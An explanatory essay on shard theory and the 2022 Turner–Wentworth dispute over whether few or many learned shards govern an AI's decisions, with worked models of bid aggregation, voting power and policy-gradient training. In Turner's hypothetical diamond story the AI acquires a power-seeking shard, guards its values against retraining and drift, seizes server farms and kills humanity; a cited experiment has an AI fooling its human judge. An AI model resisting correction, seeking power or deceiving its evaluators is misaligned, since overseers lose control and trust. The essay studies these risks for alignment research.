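# Do a few learned values or many govern an AI's decisions, and does it matter for the stability of those values?

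## Shards, stable values and the 2022 dispute

Shard theory is a hypothesis about how a learning system, whether a person or a trained AI, acquires values. It holds that learning leaves the system with many separate influences on its decisions, called shards, each active in some situations and dormant in others. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, did most of the work on it. The main statement of the theory is *Shard Theory* (2022), a series of essays by Pope, Turner and colleagues on the web forum LessWrong.

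In October 2022, Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* used the theory to describe how someone might train an AI to care about diamonds. John Wentworth, another researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to get AI systems to want what their makers intend), objected in the comments. They first argued about labelling mistakes, and later about whether each of the agent's decisions would be dominated by one or a few shards or shared among many. Turner thought this mattered a good deal. An agent that can rewrite itself will presumably settle at some point on values to keep, and he expected an agent with many shards to be more likely to keep something its trainers wanted. Wentworth did not see why having more shards would help.

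### From reward to shards

In reinforcement learning a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes so as to act more often in the ways that led to high reward. The system's rule for choosing actions is its policy. In a modern AI the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. Policy gradient methods adjust those weights directly. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the network takes action a in situation s, and θ for the weights. After the network has acted and received a reward R, the simplest method of this kind makes the change

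θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ log π(a|s)

where the last term is the direction in which to move the weights so that a becomes more probable in s, and α is a small step size. A positive reward moves the weights that way, a negative reward moves them the opposite way, and a larger reward moves them further. In practice the method averages such changes over a batch of experience.

Reward appears in this formula only as a multiplier. The update strengthens the computation that produced the rewarded action, but it gives the network no description of reward and no instruction to want it. Shard theory is an attempt to describe the kind of mind that forms after thousands of such updates.

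The standard example, from Pope and Turner's central essay *The shard theory of human values*, is a baby with a pouch of juice. The baby's brain has innate circuitry that fires when the baby tastes sugar. When juice triggers it, learning strengthens whatever the brain was just doing. At first, this may just be grabbing at a pouch within reach. Later rewards strengthen more elaborate behaviour, such as moving around to find the pouch and, later still, modelling where an unseen pouch might be and planning a route to it. By this stage the child has a juice shard, a body of learned computation that steers the child towards juice when something in the situation activates it.

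CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary of that essay, gives a social example. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre activates. The brain then strengthens the earlier thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. This process is called credit assignment, and enough repetitions of it produce a friendship shard.

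These stories are about people, and the theory depends on their applying to machines too. *Shard Theory: An Overview* (Udell, 2022) describes the theory as an attempt to explain how the rewards an agent receives relate to the values it learns. It compares the older, inner parts of the human brain to the reward system and the neocortex to the trained network, though Udell calls the comparison coarse. He wrote the overview under Wentworth's supervision in a training programme for alignment researchers, so Wentworth was already familiar with the theory when he later criticised it.

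A shard's activation contexts are the situations that activate it. A shard may contain narrower influences, called subshards. For example, wanting to see diamonds and wanting to own them are different subshards, and they can favor different plans. A shard's bid is its influence for or against a plan. A shard bids for a plan when its activity makes the agent more likely to carry the plan out. The term is a metaphor and doesn't imply that the shard has a mind.

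The word also leaves open how the bids combine. One reader of the essay was struck by its similarity to Stephan Guyenet's account, in his book *The Hungry Brain*, of how a lamprey decides what to do. Regions of the lamprey's brain, such as one for fleeing a predator and another for building a nest, send competing signals to a structure called the striatum, which lets the strongest through and holds back the rest. A fish cannot flee and build at once, but a plan that runs over days could reflect many weak bids added together. Shard theory as such does not specify which arrangement an AI would have.

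### Utility functions and reflective stability

In a rival model of decision-making, standard in economics and in much of the older writing on AI, the agent has a utility function, which is a single scale of value by which it ranks all uncertain prospects consistently. This function, U, assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent ranks a prospect by its expected utility, the sum of p(x) · U(x) over the possible outcomes x, where p(x) is the probability of x.

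Suppose an agent can have two diamonds for certain, or toss a coin for five diamonds or none. If its utility is the number of diamonds, the expected utilities are 2 and 2.5, and it takes the toss. If its utility is the square root of that number, they are about 1.41 and 1.12, and it takes the sure two. Both agents have utility functions, but the second is more averse to risk. Neither can prefer the toss in one room and the sure two in the next when the outcomes and odds are the same in both. A collection of shards can, because the second room may activate a shard that was inactive in the first.

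Values are reflectively stable if an agent would keep them after examining them with the power to change them. A smoker's craving fails this test if the smoker would delete it given the chance. An agent that cares about making diamonds has a reason to keep that value if it foresees that it would make fewer diamonds without it. Values that no human would want can pass the test, because an AI could have every reason, by its own standards, to keep them. This is why alignment researchers care so much about what an AI values when it gains the power to edit itself.

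### Turner's diamond story

Diamonds are a stand-in for human values, which are complicated. People disagree about what a good future would contain, but it is fairly easy to tell whether an AI is making diamonds. The example therefore isolates the question of whether training can give an AI a chosen value that lasts. Turner counts the story a success if the AI ends up making lots of diamonds, even if it kills everyone on the way, as it does in the story. He was not trying to get an agent that cares only about maximising diamonds, which he thought extremely hard to produce. He also warned that he had made up the details, and that he thought human-level AI was more likely to come from language modelling than from the kind of training he described.

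In pretraining, a large network learns to predict images, text and other data, and in doing so forms concepts, including a concept of diamond much like the human one. It then learns to act by imitating people, first in simulation and then in a robot body. Turner puts more examples of diamonds than usual in the data, including recordings of people who walk towards diamonds because they want them.

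The trainers then switch to policy gradients and reward the AI for going near diamonds, which it already does some of the time because of imitation. Turner argues that the easiest way for the update to strengthen this behaviour is to use the diamond concept the network already has, so that the AI learns to approach when a diamond is nearby. In his picture, the more strongly the network represents a nearby diamond, the more strongly it leans towards approaching. He therefore thinks nobody has to decide in advance how pure a diamond must be, since the AI will steer towards typical ones.

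The same rewards could also strengthen a rule about gems, shiny things, or objects in general. To discourage those rules, the trainers change the scene and penalise the AI for approaching a sapphire, five chairs, or something white and shiny that is not a diamond. Turner accepts that some stray rules will form anyway, because he wants a powerful diamond shard but does not need it to be the only shard.

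The tasks get harder, from walking up to a diamond to winning simulated chess games and solving real mazes, always with a diamond and a reward at the end. Each success may create a new shard, perhaps for solving mazes, but the diamond shard gains the most overall because diamonds are present at every reward. Within it, training reinforces the subshards that pursue diamonds more aggressively more than the others. The trainers also offer lotteries much like the one above, penalising the sure two diamonds and rewarding the gamble on five, which makes the AI behave more like a diamond maximiser in such choices. A power-seeking shard also forms, because gaining power helps with so many tasks, and weaker shards form for reward itself and for human approval.

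Next the AI becomes reflective. It is still learning to predict what it will observe, and because that depends partly on its own actions, it has to learn what motivates them. Turner gives the example of a person who wants pretzels only when she is near a bag of them. Unless she knows this about herself, she will wrongly predict that she will walk past the bag and leave the house without eating. An AI that knows itself this way can also foresee value drift, a change in what it cares about, which might come from further training, new contexts or its own modifications. If diamonds still dominate its decisions, it avoids plans that would make it care less about diamonds, because it expects those plans to result in fewer diamonds. Turner imagines it setting tripwires that restore an earlier copy of its weights, and capping how strongly any one shard can activate. In his scenario it also takes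 over the world's server farms and gets rid of humanity, and can then modify itself without hurry.

These are the major shards that Turner lists for the AI at this point:

| Shard | Subshard | Where it mostly activates |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Acquiring diamonds | Most situations; this subshard leads the rest |
| | Being near diamonds | When the AI can easily bring diamonds close |
| | Seeing diamonds | When diamonds are nearby |
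| | Producing diamonds | When materials and technology are nearby |
| Power-seeking | | Most situations, above all when the AI can widen its options or improve its odds of survival |
| Reward | | Where reward was easy to get in the past |
| Games | Playing | When a video game is nearby |
| | Winning | During a game |
| Human approval (weak) | | Near humans, in settings like those of early training |

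The shards still interfere with one another. Suppose some diamonds are nearby, and the AI also has a brief chance to acquire 100 more farther away. The subshard for seeing diamonds activates, the AI goes to look at the nearby ones, and it misses the chance. If it had acquired the 100 first, it would have had more diamonds and could still have gone to look at the nearby ones. A more coherent policy would therefore serve some subshards better and none worse, which economists call a Pareto improvement, so the AI rewrites itself to follow such a policy.

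Turner calls this step a values handshake. The shards active at the time agree on one joint set of values, and the agent acts on that set from then on. In his account, the result is a reflectively stable utility function that applies in every context. Because the aggressive diamond subshards had directed the AI for most of its life, the agreement favours them, and the AI makes a great many diamonds. He says little about how shards, most of which cannot plan or negotiate, would reach this agreement.

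Turner closed with a list of what could go wrong. Shard theory might be a poor description of AI. The trainers might fail to produce the diamond concept or the diamond shard, or other shards might later remove the diamond shard. The AI's understanding of itself might also change suddenly. If it first thinks it is a robot and then discovers that it is a program spread over a server farm, it is not obvious what wanting to be near diamonds would then mean. Turner thought the questions about early training were the easiest to check, because researchers could study them in existing networks.

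### The exchange beneath the post

Wentworth thought most pieces of the story were basically right, but that one assumption was fatal. Turner had written that a rule based on diamonds would perfectly separate the cases where approaching earns a reward from those where it earns a penalty. (He later softened the wording.) Wentworth pointed out that this holds only if the people giving the rewards never make mistakes. If they do, a shard that tracks what they actually reward will fit the training better than one that tracks diamonds, and training will favour it. The diamond shard is an intended shard, which steers the agent toward what the trainers wanted it to care about. Its competitor is a proxy shard, which steers the agent toward something that only coincided with the intended goal during training.

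His smaller complaints were that rewarding an AI for approaching diamonds gives it no reason to create any, and that it might even come to dislike diamonds that are far away. He suggested rewarding it for the amount of diamond in existence. Turner agreed that the curriculum could include a reward for making diamonds, but he suspected that the subshard for acquiring diamonds would lead the AI to make them anyway. He compared this to his own liking for the idea of building swarms of solar collectors around stars, which he had never been rewarded for doing.

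Pope first answered the main objection by arguing that, to learn the labelling process, a network would have to infer a distant cause behind its rewards, which learning systems are bad at. People do not usually end up pursuing the activation of their own reward circuitry, and they discovered that circuitry only through neuroscience. He added that a neural network that meets exceptions to a simple rule will readily memorise the exceptions and keep the rule. Wentworth partly accepted this but thought the objection still held, because human errors have simple patterns that an AI can learn without modelling the person who makes them. He cited an earlier experiment in training from human feedback, in which an AI learned to hold a gripper in front of a ball so that the human judge would think it had grasped the ball.

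In his next reply, Pope agreed that something like this happens, but he saw training as more "ensembly" than Wentworth did. He expected a distorted diamond shard to exist alongside the true one instead of replacing it, and both to be part of a giant ensemble of shards, each based on a slightly different idea of what a diamond is. Such an agent's tastes would reflect its training. It might prefer cut and polished stones to a plain slab of pure diamond, because the people who rewarded it thought of diamonds as jewellery.

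Turner replied similarly to another critic, Nate Soares. In *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem* (13 October 2022), Soares predicted subgoals about glittering things, stones cut in stylised ways and closeness to diamond. Turner asked why Soares had written "rather than" instead of "in addition to". Turner granted that the diamond shard might fail to form properly and called this a primary way for the story to go wrong, but he regarded it as a matter for research. Soares also objected that Turner's account of reflection did not address the difficulty, because it showed only that the AI could tell it had shards.

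Wentworth had asked Pope why the ensembling mattered. He could imagine it mattering if each shard were intelligent and could veto plans, because an intended shard could then refuse any plan that left it worse off. But Turner thought such vetoes would not arise, and the argument also required at least one shard that matched the trainers' intention exactly. If every shard were a somewhat faulty proxy, Wentworth expected some actions to exploit all the faults together. If the shards instead voted with weights, he expected training to concentrate the weight, perhaps exponentially, on those that best predicted reward, including any mistakes in the reward.

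Turner replied that if one person likes coffee and another does not, nobody expects them to become bitter enemies if each is left to think their values through. He guessed that this is because people are guided by thousands of subshards and do not search for the plan that scores highest on one perfect criterion, so removing a single subshard does not ruin the whole. For an agent interested in diamonds, he named subshards for shiny objects, gems, bright objects, power, seeing diamonds and knowing that a diamond is near. His reply divided values much more finely than the story in his post, which had a handful of major shards and a single subshard leading in most situations.

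He offered this as a first intuition for why arguments from Goodhart's law seemed wrong to him. As alignment researchers use the term, Goodhart's law is the claim that a measure which usually tracks what one wants will stop tracking it once something optimises hard for the measure. He felt that such arguments applied to an AI that searches every possible plan for the one that scores highest on a precise utility function.

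Elsewhere in the thread, Turner asked what would go wrong if he rewarded the AI 99 per cent of the time for cut gems and 90 per cent of the time for uncut ones. Wentworth answered that not much would, because a missing reward is the harmless kind of error. He said the dangerous kind is a reward for a convincing fake, since it strengthens a shard for things that look like diamonds, and that shard will prevail when it later conflicts with the shard for real diamonds. Turner replied that the agent would then value both real diamonds and lookalikes, and that most of its other rewards would do little to strengthen the lookalike shard.

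Turner connected the argument about training to the argument about how many shards govern decisions. He wrote that if Wentworth was right about exponential weights, relatively few subshards, or maybe even just one, would control many more situations, and fewer subshards would influence the values that come out of the handshake. Wentworth did not think the exponential form was essential. He had wanted to point to a group of reasons why rewarding a proxy produces an agent that cares about the proxy. He wrote that the contrast between one or a few shards dominating each decision and a large ensemble sharing it seemed "very central and cruxy" to Turner, but that he still did not see why it mattered.

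He disagreed on three more points. First, he said that coffee drinkers live peacefully with everyone else for reasons unrelated to shards. Someone who likes coffee wants to drink it, but doesn't particularly want to fill the universe with it or make others like it, so there is little to fight about. Second, he said that an agent that searches for plans by rules of thumb can still be maximising a single value function, in an approximate and distributed way. Third, he said that removing one subshard from a human can be ruinous, as in Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that creatures like us without a capacity for boredom would build a dystopia.

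Turner defended the coffee example, saying that liking coffee does come from a shard because it is an influence that switches on in certain situations and pulls a person towards a future with coffee in it. He argued that even someone who objected to other people's coffee would be a nuisance to them rather than a mortal enemy, and might drop the objection on reflection if the rest of their values did not support it. He thought the number of shards mattered because the more interests there are at a bargaining table, the greater the chance that some of them are aligned with what one wants, though he said this did not fully express the intuition.

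## What it means for few or many shards to govern a decision

Turner's remark about the bargaining table depends on what counts as an interest there, and he and Wentworth moved between three counts. The first is the total number of shards an agent has. The second is the number active in a given context, which is only some of the total. The third is the number of decisive shards, which are the active shards whose removal would change the choice. There are a few of these, or possibly none.

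The number of shards an agent has can differ greatly from the number that govern a given decision. For example, an agent might have 3,000 shards, with forty active when it enters a kitchen. If one of the forty bids so strongly that the other thirty-nine together can't outweigh it, influence over that decision is concentrated. In an agent with only fifty shards, influence is spread out if all fifty are active in every situation and its choices come from the sum of their small bids.

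Turner's "thousands of subshards" is a total, while Wentworth's phrase about one or a few shards dominating each decision refers only to decisive shards. Turner's inference from few controlling subshards to few at the values handshake also involves active shards. It needs a further assumption, because a shard can be active in every decision without ever determining one, just as someone on a diet can want cake at every party and never eat any.

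The number of decisive shards is also a property of each decision rather than of the agent as a whole. In well-known psychology experiments, people obeyed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. Shard theory's explanation is that his coat and manner activate a deference shard, which earlier encounters with authority strengthened. A chihuahua would not activate the same shard. So an agent could have exactly one decisive shard in each of a thousand contexts, but a different one each time, so that a thousand shards govern its behavior overall. Turner's worry about a few subshards controlling many more situations applies to an agent in which the same few shards are repeatedly decisive, and much less to this one.

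### Four rules for combining bids

Which shards are decisive also depends on how the bids combine. Suppose Turner's diamond-trained robot has four active shards and four options. Positive numbers are bids for a plan, negative numbers are bids against it, and waiting is set at zero.

| Shard | Dig for diamonds | Trade for diamonds | Enter a chess tournament | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | +9 | +5 | −4 | 0 |
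| Power-seeking | −2 | +2 | +4 | 0 |
| Games | −2 | −1 | +3 | 0 |
| Human approval | −3 | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| Sum | +2 | +7 | +5 | 0 |

If the bids are added, the agent trades, because that plan has the largest sum. Under weighted voting, each shard's whole weight goes to the plan it bids for most, however strong the bid. With equal weights, the tournament wins three to one. Under winner-take-all, the strongest single bid decides, as in the lamprey's striatum, and the agent digs. Under a veto rule, any shard can block a plan it bids against. Each of the three active plans has at least one shard bidding against it, so the agent waits.

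The same bids lead to a different choice under each of the four rules, and which shards are decisive also depends on the rule. Under addition, only the diamond shard is decisive, because removing it would make the agent enter the tournament, while removing any one of the others would still leave it trading. The diamond shard is also the only decisive one under winner-take-all, and no single shard is decisive under equal voting. Under the veto rule, the diamond shard and the games shard are both decisive, since each is the only obstacle to some plan.

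Addition and winner-take-all lead to the same decision here, but under addition, the agent would dig instead of trading if the other three shards were all removed. Removing shards one at a time does not reveal this kind of joint influence.

The veto that Wentworth had in mind required intelligent shards that bargain with each other. He could imagine an argument that training selects for such bargaining even in weak systems, though he put little confidence in it. A crude veto doesn't require intelligent shards, because if the shards' bids are simply added together, a large enough negative bid will block almost anything.

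Real networks may fall between these rules. Beren Millidge (2022), in *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory*, pictures shards as loosely coupled subnetworks that compete through something like a softmax. This is a standard operation that turns a list of scores b₁, b₂, … into shares that add up to one:

share of i = exp(bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(bⱼ)

With scores of 3, 2 and 1, the shares are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If all the scores double, the top share rises to 87 per cent, and if they halve, it falls to 51 per cent. A network could therefore make influence somewhat more concentrated just by amplifying every bid, without gaining or losing a shard.

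A reader commenting on the same essay suggested that reflexive shards bid directly for an action, such as licking a lollipop in view, while others bid for control of a planning process that then searches for a good action. A shard that controls the planner can determine which plans get considered. Many shards might then influence the final choice, even though one shard had already narrowed the options to a few.

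### Shares of influence and voting power

Political scientists have a similar problem when they ask how many parties matter in a parliament. Their usual answer is the effective number of parties, which Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera introduced in 1979. If sᵢ is the share of seats that party i holds, then

effective number = 1 / Σ sᵢ²

Five equal parties give exactly 5. Unequal shares give a lower figure, because squaring makes the large shares count for more.

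The same formula works for shards if sᵢ is a shard's share of the total bidding weight, but the result can suggest a moderate spread of influence even when one shard almost always decides. Suppose one shard has 40 per cent of the weight and sixty others have 1 per cent each. The sum of squares is 0.16 + 60 × 0.0001 = 0.166, so the effective number is about 6. Suppose also that the agent has two options, a simple majority of the weight decides, and each small shard is as likely to favour one option as the other, independently of the rest. The large shard needs only eleven of the sixty to side with it, and about thirty usually will. The chance that fewer than eleven do is below one in ten million.

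Caulier and Dumont (2005), in *The effective number of relevant parties*, object to the standard measure for a similar reason. They keep the formula but replace each party's share of seats with its share of voting power, measured by an index John Banzhaf devised in 1965. To compute the index, one lists every combination of parties that could win a vote and counts how often each party is a swing, meaning that the combination would lose without it. A party's Banzhaf index is its number of swings divided by the total for all parties.

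If three parties hold 45, 45 and 10 per cent of the seats, any two can win together, and each of those two is then a swing. All three together can also win, but then no party is a swing, because any two would be enough. Each party has two of the six swings, so the smallest has a third of the voting power with a tenth of the seats. The effective number of parties is 2.4 by seats and 3 by voting power.

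Either measure can therefore give the higher figure. In one of Caulier and Dumont's examples, a party with 48 per cent of the seats faces one with 32 per cent and twenty with 1 per cent each. The effective number of parties is 2.99 by seats. By voting power it is only 1.004, because the second party would need nineteen of the twenty small ones to form a majority without the largest. In their data on twelve western European parliaments, excluding those with a single-party majority, voting power gave the higher figure about a third of the time.

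For the agent with the 40 per cent shard, the effective number by voting power is almost exactly 1, which fits how the agent behaves when its shards conflict. The figure of 6 reflects the smaller shards' share of the total weight, which could still matter if a later settlement divides things up by weight.

Banzhaf's test differs slightly from the test for a decisive shard. A party that stops supporting a proposal counts against it, whereas a removed shard counts for neither option. Removing the 40 per cent shard would change the choice only when the sixty small shards together favoured the other option, which happens about 45 per cent of the time. They would tie another 10 per cent of the time. A researcher who saw the choice change less than half the time might think the shard had moderate influence, when in fact the option it favours is nearly always chosen and the small shards often happen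 to favour the same one.

A more serious limitation of Banzhaf's index for this purpose is that it treats every combination of votes as equally likely. Caulier and Dumont defend this as a sensible starting point when nobody knows which parties will cooperate, and they note that researchers with good information can give the likelier combinations more weight. An agent's shards come out of one course of training, so they are unlikely to bid independently. The index also assumes a yes-or-no vote, while an agent usually has many plans to choose from. *Voting Power*, a survey chapter on such measures, points to ways of analysing richer choices.

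### Shards that bid together

Suppose one shard has 45 per cent of the weight and fifty-five others have 1 per cent each. The effective number by weight is 4.8. If the fifty-five bid independently, the large shard practically always wins. If they always bid the same way, they have a 55 per cent majority and the large shard loses every conflict. Only the correlation among the small shards differs between the two cases; the weights and the effective number are the same.

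Wentworth made a less precise version of this point to Pope. He said that a mix of shards need not produce a mix of behaviour, because a highly correlated group with enough of the weight has "de-facto control". So an agent with fifty-six shards can behave in every conflict as if it had one.

Partial agreement matters as well. Go back to the 40 per cent shard and its sixty small rivals, and count each small one as +1 if it sides with the large shard and −1 if it opposes it. If n such bids have an average correlation of ρ with one another, the standard deviation of their total is

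√( n · (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )

If the sixty small shards are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of their total is 7.7, and they almost never reach the −40 needed to cancel the large shard. With a correlation of only 0.2, the standard deviation rises to about 28, and they outweigh the large shard in roughly 7 per cent of decisions. A mild tendency to agree is therefore enough for the small shards to determine some decisions, and if they agreed completely they would in effect be a single large shard. Wentworth's worry that faulty proxies would fail together concerns another kind of correlation.

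Turner responded to the point about de facto control by saying he expected the diamond shard to be one of the primary shards that training produces, rather than merely hoping it would exist at some low weight. That is a reasonable defence of his story, but it depends on the intended shard being strong and gives no reason to prefer many shards to few.

### When two circuits count as one shard

All of these figures depend on where we draw the boundaries between shards. Suppose a researcher finds that the 40 per cent shard consists of forty small circuits that always bid the same way. If each counts as a separate shard, the effective number rises from 6 to 100, even though the agent hasn't changed. Turner's handful of major shards and his thousands of subshards could be the same agent described at two levels of detail.

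Pope and Turner's essay defines a shard as the context-triggered computations that are "downstream of similar historical reinforcement events". Jacob Drori, in *Operationalizing the definition of a shard*, proposes a way to make this definition measurable. Each step of reinforcement learning changes the network's weights in some direction. Drori suggests collecting many of these changes and training a sparse autoencoder on them. This is a small network that learns a set of directions and can rebuild each change by adding together only a few of them. Each learned direction would be a shard. One change may combine several directions, so a single reward can strengthen several shards.

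Drori offers this as something to try and reports no results. A list of changes to a large network's weights is enormous, so storing enough of these lists would take a lot of memory, and the autoencoder might be too large to train. He suggests working with a small part of the network or using more compact autoencoders. It is also unclear whether a few directions could rebuild each change, though he cites work from 2025 in which reinforcement learning made quite sparse changes to language models.

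Even if the method works, its count of shards depends on how many directions the researcher allows the autoencoder to learn. With more directions, it might split "approach diamonds" into one direction for cut stones and another for rough ones. Counting circuits by their training history can also separate circuits that behave identically. Two circuits that grew out of different rewards might favour the same plan in every situation the agent ever meets, which makes them one shard for the question of what governs a decision. Counting them separately is useful only if someone can find or construct a case in which they favour different plans.

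The boundaries between shards could also move, or not exist. Millidge suggests that two circuits might merge if the early parts of one help activate the other, so that they activate together more and more often. He takes seriously the possibility of "one big circuit", in which each reward slightly adjusts the whole network and no part is separate enough to call a shard. In that case, the question of how many shards govern a decision would have no answer, and Turner and Wentworth would have to state their disagreement differently.

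A related criticism of shard theory is that almost any agent's policy, even that of a perfectly rational agent with a single goal, can be divided into fragments that each apply in some situations. Finding many fragments is therefore not evidence for the theory. Its distinctive claim is that the fragments are directed at different goals.

### One value function spread over many parts

Wentworth objects that a search by rules of thumb can still maximise one value function. This is true of a single decision under the addition rule, because an agent that picks the plan with the largest sum of bids is maximising that sum, however many shards it has.

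The interesting case is what happens across contexts. Let gᵢ(s) be how active shard i is in situation s, and bᵢ(a) its bid for plan a when fully active. The agent then chooses the plan that maximises

V(a, s) = Σ gᵢ(s) · bᵢ(a)

If the shards' activations all rise and fall together, the ranking of plans never changes, and the agent has one value function however many shards compute it. If the activations change relative to one another, the ranking can differ from room to room. One can still describe the agent as maximising a single function by counting the room as part of the outcome, because the theorems about coherent choice do not specify what an outcome is. But such a description predicts very little, because it can be made to fit any behaviour.

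An agent could have fifty shards that each respond to a different sign of diamond, such as hardness, weight or sparkle, and whose bids add up to a decent estimate of how much diamond a plan will yield. That agent would be close to a pure diamond maximiser, even though all fifty shards influence its decisions. By contrast, one shard may determine what the woman who wants pretzels only when she is near a bag of them does in any given room, yet she has no consistent ranking of pretzels against leaving the house.

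How many shards govern a decision is therefore a separate question from whether the agent has a single scale of value. Turner's case for many shards requires them to be for different goals. His list includes shards for gems, shiny objects and bright objects, which might be little more than signs of diamond, and a shard for power, which is a different kind of goal.

The objection is weaker under other combination rules. Suppose three shards of equal weight compare plans two at a time by majority vote. The first ranks them dig, trade, wait; the second ranks them trade, wait, dig; and the third ranks them wait, dig, trade. Digging beats trading by two to one, trading beats waiting by two to one, and waiting beats digging by two to one. These preferences form a cycle, so no value function over the three plans can reproduce them.

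### Observations that would separate the cases

A preference for cut and polished diamonds, which Pope expected from a large ensemble of shards, would be weak evidence that many shards govern an agent's decisions. An agent with a single diamond shard would show the same preference if that shard bid more strongly for polished stones. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to intervene on the shards, or at least put the agent in situations where the shards conflict.

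One intervention is to gradually strengthen a single bid. If the games shard's bid for the chess tournament rises from 3 to 6, the tournament's sum becomes 8, and an agent that adds bids switches to it from trading. A winner-take-all agent still chooses digging, because the bid of 9 for digging is still the strongest. The result under voting doesn't change, since the games shard already favoured the tournament. Under the veto rule, a stronger bid from one shard doesn't remove another shard's objection.

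A second method is to remove shards, alone and in groups, and find the smallest group whose removal changes the choice. This has to be repeated over many decisions, because even when a hundred equal shards share a decision, one of them can be decisive if the vote is close. Influence is concentrated when the same small group is decisive repeatedly, including when the other shards clearly favor a different choice. In the example with the unanimous block, no single removal changes the outcome of a conflict, and reversing one requires removing eleven members of the block. The block can still be identified because its members always vote together. If a removal has no effect, the removed shards may still have influenced the choice, because a network may contain backup circuits that take over.

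To test Wentworth's objection, researchers would need a different experiment, in which they offer the agent the same outcomes at the same odds in many settings. If its ranking of the outcomes stays the same while researchers activate different shards, the shards together lead it to pursue something close to one value. If the ranking changes with the setting, and not because the agent has learned something new about the outcomes, no single utility function over those outcomes describes what it wants.

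## How training divides influence among shards

Wentworth thought a shard's weight grows exponentially with the number of bits it correctly predicts, so he expected training to concentrate weight on the shards that best predict reward. Turner replied that human values clearly don't develop this way. He guessed instead that a shard's weight depends linearly on its error rate in a given kind of situation, and exponentially on how far it is from the concepts the network has at the time of the update.

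### Exponential and linear weighting

Wentworth's rule treats shards as competing hypotheses about the reward. In Bayesian statistics, each hypothesis starts with a prior weight, and each observation multiplies that weight by the observation's probability under that hypothesis. A bit is one doubling of the odds.

Suppose the trainers give 1,000 rewards, the most Turner had in mind for teaching the robot to approach diamonds. Of these, 990 are for real diamonds and ten are for glass fakes that fooled the trainers. A diamond shard and a shard for anything that looks like a diamond predict the 990 equally well. The lookalike shard also predicts the other ten, while the diamond shard gives each of them only even odds. Each of the ten is therefore worth one bit, which doubles the lookalike shard's influence relative to the diamond shard's, and it finishes ahead by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1. Under a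 linear rule, where a shard gains one unit of influence for each reward it accounts for, it would finish ahead by only 1,000 to 990.

One bit per error is a low estimate of the diamond shard's loss. If the shard assigned a probability of only 1 per cent to a fake being rewarded, it would lose more than six bits on each error.

A shard's distance from the network's existing concepts can change the result. Wentworth compared a shard to a sentence in the network's internal language, with longer sentences harder to learn. If the lookalike shard takes ten more bits to specify than the diamond shard, and each extra bit halves its weight, its weight falls by a factor of 1,024. Turner never wrote his rule as a formula, but a simple version would divide the lookalike shard's linear score by that factor.

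| Case | Exponential rule | Turner's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rewards, both shards equally close to existing concepts | Lookalike leads 1,024 to 1 | Lookalike leads 1,000 to 990 |
| 1,000 rewards, lookalike shard ten bits farther away | Tie | Diamond leads about 1,014 to 1 |
| 10,000 rewards with the same error rate, lookalike ten bits farther away | Lookalike leads 2⁹⁰ to 1 | Diamond leads about 1,014 to 1 |

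Under the exponential rule, a proxy that fits the rewards even slightly better will eventually prevail, because evidence from errors accumulates during training while the penalty for complexity stays fixed. Under Turner's rule, the error rate is 1 per cent however long training lasts, and the shard closer to existing concepts keeps its lead.

Turner thought the diamond shard would have that advantage, because pretraining supplies a concept of diamond and the robot has never seen its trainers handing out rewards. Wentworth replied that a shard for approaching or producing diamonds isn't a single concept in the network either, since the network has to build it from several. He also argued that "diamonds, plus fakes good enough to fool most people" is quite a natural category, because both are used in the same jewellery. If he is right about the category, the first row of the table applies,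 and the proxy dominates under one rule but roughly ties under the other.

### What policy gradients do

Turner also objected that his agent isn't predicting rewards at all, and asked to talk about the actual updates. In the simplest case they support him. Give each shard an adjustable strength wᵢ, so that the score of action a in situation s is the sum of wᵢ · gᵢ(s) · bᵢ(a), where gᵢ is the shard's activity and bᵢ its bid. If a softmax turns these scores into probabilities, the policy gradient formula becomes

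wᵢ ← wᵢ + α · R · gᵢ(s) · ( bᵢ(a) − b̄ᵢ(s) )

where b̄ᵢ(s) is the shard's average bid over all the actions available, weighted by how likely the agent was to take each. A reward strengthens a shard if the shard favoured the chosen action more than the alternatives.

A shard's existing strength affects the update only through the agent's overall probabilities, which are the same for every shard. Two shards that are equally active and make the same bids therefore gain the same amount, even if one is already a hundred times stronger. Suppose a hundred such shards start at zero and all bid for approaching a diamond. Once their bids add up to about 4.6, the agent approaches 99 per cent of the time, and each shard has contributed about 0.046. Ordinary training here produces Pope's giant ensemble.

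Rewards strengthen more active shards more, which is the basis for Turner's claim that training will use the diamond concept. If one shard is twice as active as another, each reward strengthens it twice as much. Its activity also multiplies its influence on the decision, so that influence grows four times as fast. Turner suggests putting a written label under the diamond so that the concept activates more strongly.

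If a shard bids 1 for approaching and 0 for not approaching, the bracket in the formula equals 1 − p, where p is the probability of approaching. It falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.01 at p = 0.99. Once the existing shards make approaching almost certain, further rewards barely strengthen any shard, so one that forms late gains very little strength.

This factor also gives the ten errors more weight than a simple count would. Suppose the diamond and lookalike shards each have a strength of 2. Near a real diamond both are active, the total is 4, and 1 − p is about 0.018. Near a fake only the lookalike shard is active, the total is 2, and 1 − p is about 0.119. A reward for a fake then strengthens the lookalike shard 6.6 times as much as a reward for a real diamond does. The lookalike shard's advantage is therefore larger than 1,000 to 990, though it isn't exponential.

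Linear gains can still produce exponential differences if the shards themselves compete through a softmax, as Millidge pictured. Suppose each reward adds a fixed amount to the score of every shard that favoured the action. If that amount is 0.69, ten extra rewards put the lookalike shard about 1,000 to 1 ahead, as under Wentworth's rule, but if it is 0.01, they put it only about 1.1 to 1 ahead. Turner and Wentworth could therefore be describing the same agent, with Turner's rule applying to the shards' scores and Wentworth's to their shares of influence. How much the difference matters would depend on how much each reward adds to a score.

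### Missed rewards and rewards for fakes

In Turner's example of missed rewards, a robot that approaches 500 cut gems and 500 uncut ones receives 495 rewards for the cut gems and 450 for the uncut. A shard for cut gems would gain about 10 per cent more than one for uncut gems, and a shard for diamonds in general would gain from all 945 rewards. A missed reward has R = 0, so in the basic formula it changes nothing. (Many practical methods subtract the average reward first, which turns a miss into a mild penalty.)

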